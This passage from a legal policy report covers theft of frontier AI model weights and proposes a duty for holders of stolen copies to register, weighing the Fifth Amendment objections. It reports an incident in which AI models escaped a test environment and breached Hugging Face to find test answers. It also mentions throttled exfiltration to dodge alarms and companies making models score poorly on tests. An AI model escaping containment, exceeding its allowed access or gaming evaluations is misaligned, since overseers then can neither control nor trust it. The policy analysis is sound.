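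In both cases the leak seems to have started with someone who had permission to use the files. SB 53 would still cover such a leak if the model were large enough, because copying weights out of the systems where they belong is exfiltration even if the person could lawfully open them. But the leak would again have to result in an injury.

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of weights from a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers have confirmed only other kinds of unauthorised access. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million answers from its Claude models, apparently for distillation. The weights clauses in the California and New York laws do not apply to this case because nobody gained access to the weights.

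The most serious incident so far was a break-in carried out by AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of their safeguards reduced. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. The breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion and made sure its supply chain remained intact. Neither account mentions theft of frontier weights.

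OpenAI does not publish GPT-5.6 Sol's training compute. For a leading model of 2026, it is almost certainly above 10^25 operations and probably above 10^26, so this report assumes that the laws cover it. SB 53's weights clause still would not require a report. The most relevant clause covers models that use deceptive techniques to subvert their developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI could say that it was testing for this kind of hacking, and a regulator could answer that the test was not designed to make the models escape. The EU Code is simpler because it requires the developer to report a serious cyberattack involving the model within five days.

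If the models had also copied OpenAI's own weights to an outside server, the Code would have covered that, but California's weights clause would not have required a report until someone was injured.

### Thefts that nobody notices

All these deadlines start when the developer finds out about the incident. If A never notices the theft, it never has to report it, and B can keep the copy for years without any regulator knowing.

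A careful thief has a fair chance of going unnoticed. The weights of A's model take up two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, B could copy them in about four and a half hours, and the traffic might set off an alarm. If B limits itself to 10 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a few video streams, the copying takes

(1.6 × 10^13) / 10^7 = 1.6 × 10^6 seconds,

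or about 18 and a half days. Traffic at that rate is much harder to pick out in a company that moves huge amounts of data every day. An insider with a portable drive might not create any outside traffic at all.

The victim may also not be the first to know about a theft. Hugging Face issued its alert about the July break-in several days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. If A's weights were stolen, the first sign might be a new service whose answers closely resemble those of A's model, and a customer or competitor could notice the resemblance before A did.

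Developers have reasons not to investigate too closely or disclose much of what they find. Reporting a theft reveals to a regulator that the company's security failed, and could lead to questions about whether the company followed its own framework. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology, but not its models. OpenAI told its staff that April, but The New York Times reported in 2024 that the company had not informed the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. None of the present laws would have required OpenAI to report the break-in, since the hacker did not reach any weights and nobody was hurt.

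A's report does not change B's duties, even if it is prompt and complete. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass the report to the federal government or to other state agencies, and the police may start looking for B because of it. But the Office cannot order B to test the model, restore its safeguards or delete the copy, even if the report gives B's name and address.

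## Proposals to put duties on whoever holds or supplies a model

When developer A reports the theft of its model, holder B still has no duties to most regulators. Legislators could change that by attaching duties to something other than training. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers and lawyers debated whether duties in AI law should depend on training compute, company size or a model's tested ability. They worried mainly about developers who might stay below a threshold, and few of them discussed people who hold a model they did not train. Their proposals would still have quite different results for B.

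### Leaving theft to the criminal law

Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only as a first filter, and they think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. They give tort and criminal law, which apply after someone has done wrong, as clear examples. If they are right, B's case reveals no gap, because the threshold identifies A and criminal law covers B. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, also treats the threshold as a filter that leads to further scrutiny. Caputo (2025) adds that rules aimed at large training runs keep the burden off people who only use models.

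People who favour a training trigger usually deal with theft by requiring the developer to prevent it. The EU's AI Act already does this, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Code of Practice expects companies to test their security with simulated attacks. *Certified Safe* (2024) would go further and require a regulator's approval, as aviation authorities approve new types of aircraft. The regulator would have to verify a developer's security before it started a training run above the threshold, and the developer would need a second approval before selling the model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that private lawsuits could also play a role. A court could treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer should have foreseen sophisticated attempts to steal the weights, which would help someone injured by whoever acquired the stolen model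 to sue the developer for negligence.

There are decent reasons to stop there. No developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a model above either threshold, prison sentences for stealing trade secrets are harsher than any penalty in the compute laws, and a duty triggered by training places no burden on people who innocently hold a model. But criminal law helps only after someone has found B, and until then it gives the government no information about the copy. Requiring approval before training has the same limit, because B plans no training and so never applies.

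Even research on gaps in compute thresholds has mostly overlooked theft, which gives the thief a trained model without using any training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four ways to get a capable model with less training compute: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model to train another, enlarging a trained model, and using more compute at inference. They estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten and that enlarging a model can cut it by 20% to 76%.

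One of their proposals could be adapted for holders who train. They recommend counting fine-tuning towards the US threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because gains in general performance become noticeable at about that level. For A's model that is

0.15 × (3 × 10^26) = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A legislature could use the same figure to decide when a holder becomes a developer, though Pistillo and Villalobos do not propose this. B's run of 5 × 10^25 operations in Case 3 would then make it a developer, but its run of 2 × 10^24 would not. B would still have no duties in Cases 1 and 2, where it trains nothing.

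### Companies that spend a billion dollars

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies instead of models. They argue that training compute is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly too small to be covered by SB 1047. They also argue that some risks do not come from any particular model. A company might guard its research secrets badly, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security. American law often regulates banks and insurers this way because their products change quickly and the danger depends on how the whole firm behaves.

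Their sample clause covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. B spends nothing on research in Cases 1 and 2. Its largest training run in Case 3 costs about $105 million in chip rental, so B could do nine such runs in a year and stay below the threshold. Selling access to a model is not research, so B could earn billions from A's model without being covered. A revenue threshold would at least cover B after a year of high revenue, as long as the law did not also require B to have trained a model.

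The approach works much better in **Case 4**, where B is a large developer that also has A's model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company might have to regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in the models it is "training, storing, or deploying". B is storing A's model, so it would have to disclose any such findings about that model. In California, B could argue that A's model is not one of its own, but that argument would not work here. Moving the weights to a subsidiary would probably not help B either, because Ball and Ramakrishnan would borrow tests that courts already use to treat linked companies as one, such as the common control test in banking.

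They accept that their rule would miss many dangerous actors if powerful capabilities became widespread. They mainly have in mind models becoming cheaper to build, but a theft has the same effect immediately, because it gives a frontier model to someone with no research budget. The self-regulatory organisation proposed in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, has a similar limit. This industry body's rules would legally bind all frontier AI developers, but they would not cover B in Cases 1 and 2, because B has developed nothing.

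### Tested ability and compute used after training

Other critics would keep the focus on models but measure them differently. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at a given scale. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, whose research lab Hooker led, suggests thresholds that move over time, other measures alongside compute, and clearer rules for counting operations. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's criticism overlooks how limited a role thresholds play in existing laws.

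The criticism has become harder to answer since late 2024, when developers began selling models that spend longer working on a question before answering. These models may write out many intermediate steps, or produce several answers and choose the best. This uses inference compute, which training thresholds don't count. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the threshold may therefore perform like one above it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the same problem among the main threats to compute rules, along with distillation and cheap fine-tuning.

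Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute for each answer usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the European and the American thresholds, could perform about as well as A's model if its user paid for the extra inference. They recommend that regulators take inference into account when calculating whether a model is above a threshold.

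A rule that counted inference would be the first compute rule to count something B does in Cases 1 and 2. The amounts are far too small, though. If the law simply added up a holder's inference and set the limit at 10^26 operations, a service running on 10,000 H100s at 10% of their peak speed would reach it after a little over three years:

10^26 / (10^4 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.1) ≈ 10^8 seconds.

On 25 H100s at the same efficiency, B would need about 1,300 years. A lower limit would cover thousands of ordinary businesses that run lawful models. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* also objects that such a threshold would be harder to apply because it would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

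A legislature could replace the compute count with tests of what a model can do. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal government's AI testing centre define frontier models by the capabilities that create the risks, and keep that definition up to date. The EU can already designate a model based on its capabilities. Testing suits stolen models in one respect, because A's results also apply to an exact copy.

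Heim and Koessler object to using capability tests as the first filter because nobody can test a model before it is trained, it is very hard to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a company can design a model to do badly on the tests. The first objection no longer applies after a theft, since the model is already trained, but the others become more serious. B has no reason to look for dangerous abilities, and if it has removed the safeguards, A's old results understate the danger. A regulator could buy access in Case 2 and run its own tests, but in Case 1 it would have nothing to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if discovering a dangerous ability triggers the law, companies will be tempted not to investigate.

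A definition that follows the frontier may also stop covering a stolen model over time. If B steals A's model in 2026 and the most advanced models are much better by 2029, B's copy may no longer meet the definition, although it can still do everything it could when it was stolen. This matters little if anyone can download an equally capable model by then, but it matters a good deal if developers have kept the dangerous abilities out of the models they publish.

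Better tests would identify more of the dangerous models, but as long as the duties fall on "the developer", B would still have none in Cases 1 and 2.

### Drafting a clause for holders

Hardly anyone seems to have proposed putting duties on whoever holds a model, and no prominent proposal appears to require a person holding stolen weights to report them. Ball and Ramakrishnan come closest, saying that strict rules on using and possessing powerful models could conceivably be called for if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They do not recommend such rules, because of the danger to personal liberty, and they doubt that the rules would work without close cooperation between countries. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) discusses a scenario in which a state steals the weights of a very powerful American model, but only to test whether the federal government could detect and respond to the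 threat.

Other areas of law do regulate possession. American laboratories must register before they hold certain dangerous pathogens and must report a theft immediately, even if nobody has been hurt. The 2023 executive order also required anyone who possessed a large enough computing cluster to report it. A similar clause for models could read:

> Anyone who controls a copy of the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must notify the regulator within 14 days and take on the duties of the model's developer.

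To "control" a copy here means to be able to copy, run or delete it, whether on one's own machines or rented ones. This definition makes it unnecessary to decide whether B possesses weights stored on somebody else's server. The clause covers B in all four cases from the day it copies the files, whatever B intends to do with them.

This clause also covers many people who have done nothing wrong. A's cloud company may be able to copy or delete the weights on its servers, and a bank may have a licence from A to run the model in its own data centre. Anyone who downloads a large enough open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights, would have to register too. This would be an immediate problem at the European threshold, because *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts at least one freely downloadable model, Llama 3.1 405B, at or above 10^25 operations.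 Omaar, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected that even the American reporting rule of 2024 could burden open-source projects, and this clause would also burden all of their users. Some of those users do useful work, such as testing security. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* explains that security testers can breach AI companies' usage policies even when they have full permission to attack a client's systems, so they run open-weight models on their own machines.

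The legislature could exclude these people by adding conditions on knowledge and authorisation:

> Anyone who controls a copy of the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and knows or has reason to know that they obtained it without the developer's authorisation, must notify the regulator within 72 hours, keep the copy secure and stop supplying it to others.

When a company stores files for somebody else, the customer would have to hold the authorisation. Otherwise a cloud company could say it received the files lawfully from B.

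| Who controls the copy | Clause without conditions | Clause with both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A's cloud company | Covered | Not covered |
| A bank with a licence from A | Covered | Not covered |
| A person who downloads weights that A published | Covered | Not covered |
| B, in all four cases | Covered | Covered |
| C, who buys the weights from B | Covered | Covered once it has reason to know |
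| A data centre that stores B's copy | Covered | Covered once it has reason to know |
| A person who downloads weights that B leaked | Covered | Covered if the person knows of the leak |

The clause should define "authorisation" only by how the person got the copy. Some open-weight licences forbid particular uses, and a user who breaks such a term should not count as the holder of a stolen model. The clause should also stop applying if A later publishes the weights itself, because B's copy is then no different from anyone else's.

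The clause is harder to apply to leaks. If B posts the weights online and 50,000 people download them, it requires up to 50,000 notifications, most of which would give the regulator no new information. An exception for weights that are already public would reduce the paperwork but give B a reason to publish them. A better exception would excuse people who promptly delete their copies but keep the duty for anyone who offers the model to others.

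The condition on authorisation also lets some people out who arguably ought to have duties. A company that buys A's model from a liquidator is an authorised holder, and so is B if A settles with it and grants a licence. Neither becomes a developer in California just by selling access to the model. A separate rule based on supply could deal with both:

> Anyone who supplies such a model to others must carry out the developer's duties for it, unless someone else is already responsible for that copy.

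A's cloud company would have no duties under this rule, because A is responsible for the copy the company hosts. The buyer and the licensed B would have to test the model, publish the required reports and report incidents. The rule does not cover private use. A thief could not use it to make its position lawful, because the clause on unauthorised copies would still require B to stop supplying the model. The rule's main advantage, as with a deployment test in California, is that an outsider can check whom it covers.

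### Whether a thief would comply

B has already risked up to ten years in prison by taking the weights, so it is unlikely to report itself within the 72 hours the law allows. A foreign intelligence service would not consider doing so. The clause would be useless if it depended on thieves reporting themselves.

Such a duty would make B somewhat easier to punish. Prosecutors would only have to prove that B controlled the copy, knew or should have known that it was unauthorised, and did not report it. They would not have to prove an economic motive, as they must for ordinary trade secret theft, which would help against a curious hobbyist in Case 1. A regulator could also act without A's cooperation, which is useful if A would rather keep the theft secret. One more offence would add little against a commercial thief who already faces a long sentence.

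The clause would have more effect through the people B has to deal with. Existing law makes it risky to knowingly buy or handle stolen weights, but someone who discovers that weights are stolen can generally walk away without reporting it. Suppose A sends a data centre good evidence that a customer is running the stolen model. The data centre can close the account without telling a regulator, and B can move the files to another company the same day. Under the clause, the data centre would have to secure the copy and notify the regulator within 72 hours. The regulator might then learn who paid for the machines, how long the model had been running and whether B had removed its safeguards.

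Honest companies would also comply. If a company finds that an engineer has brought A's weights from a previous job, its lawyers can currently advise it to delete the files and say nothing. Under a duty to report, they would have to advise it to notify the regulator, and a company with a valuable business of its own would usually do so.

These gains depend on someone noticing the model. A data centre cannot easily tell what its customers are running, so it would usually have reason to know only after A had discovered the theft and written to it. A could also give hosting companies fingerprints of its files to check against, but the usual kind of fingerprint changes completely if B alters a single weight. And if a letter is enough to make a data centre freeze a customer's files, some companies will send false letters about their competitors. The clause would need to penalise false letters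 and give the customer a quick way to object.

The duty would do very little against a lone thief or a foreign state, but a fair amount against companies that buy, host or inherit a stolen model. Whether that is worth a new law depends on how likely such companies are to become involved. Running A's model for the public takes a lot of hardware, so B could hardly do it at any significant scale without such companies.

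### The privilege against self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution limits what the clause could demand of B personally, because it bars the government from forcing a person to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. A notice stating that B has A's weights without permission comes close to a confession, since knowingly possessing a stolen trade secret can be a crime.

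The Supreme Court considered a very similar duty in *Haynes v. United States* (1968). The National Firearms Act required people to register certain weapons, including sawn-off shotguns, and the duty fell mainly on those who had acquired them without following the Act's other rules. Anyone who registered was therefore likely to be admitting an offence. The government prosecuted Miles Haynes for possessing an unregistered weapon, and the Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination gave him a complete defence. The ruling left the Act in place but made the duty unenforceable against the people Congress most wanted to reach.

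The clause with both conditions has the same defect. It applies only to people who know, or should know, that their copy is unauthorised, and many of them will have committed a crime. The clause without conditions is easier to defend because most of the people it covers will have committed no crime. In *California v. Byers* (1971), a divided Court upheld a law that made drivers stop and give their names after an accident, partly because it applied to drivers in general rather than to a group already suspected of crime. The conditions that protect innocent holders therefore make the clause harder to enforce against people who have broken the law.

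Congress revised the Act within the year in response to *Haynes*. The maker, importer or seller of a weapon now had to register it, and the person receiving it no longer had to file anything. The revised Act also barred the government from using the information as evidence against the person who filed it, for any offence committed before or at the time of filing. Possessing a weapon not registered to oneself remained a crime. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the Court upheld the revised Act and ruled that prosecutors did not have to prove the defendants knew their hand grenades were unregistered.

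A law on models could follow the same pattern. A would register each company to which it gave a copy of the weights, and holding an unregistered copy would be an offence. B would not have to file a form that amounted to a confession, and C could check the register before buying anything. But the regulator would then get no information from B, which the reporting duty was meant to obtain. B might also plead ignorance. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required proof that a gun's owner knew of the features that brought it under the National Firearms Act. B could say that it did not know how much compute A had used, since the files do not record it.

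Alternatively, Congress could keep the duty to notify but bar prosecutors from using the notice, or anything the government learns from it, against the person who sent it. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that protection this broad can substitute for the privilege against self-incrimination. Prosecutors could still charge B, but they would have to prove that their evidence came from somewhere else. If the stolen model could help someone build a biological weapon, finding out where the copy is might well be worth losing a conviction.

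Companies, by contrast, have no privilege against self-incrimination, as the Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it applied this principle to require a man who owned all the shares in his business to hand over its records, even though they might incriminate him. A lone hacker in Case 1 could therefore refuse to notify the regulator, but a company selling access to A's model in Case 2 could not. If the manager who would normally sign the notice might go to prison because of it, the company would have to find someone else to sign.
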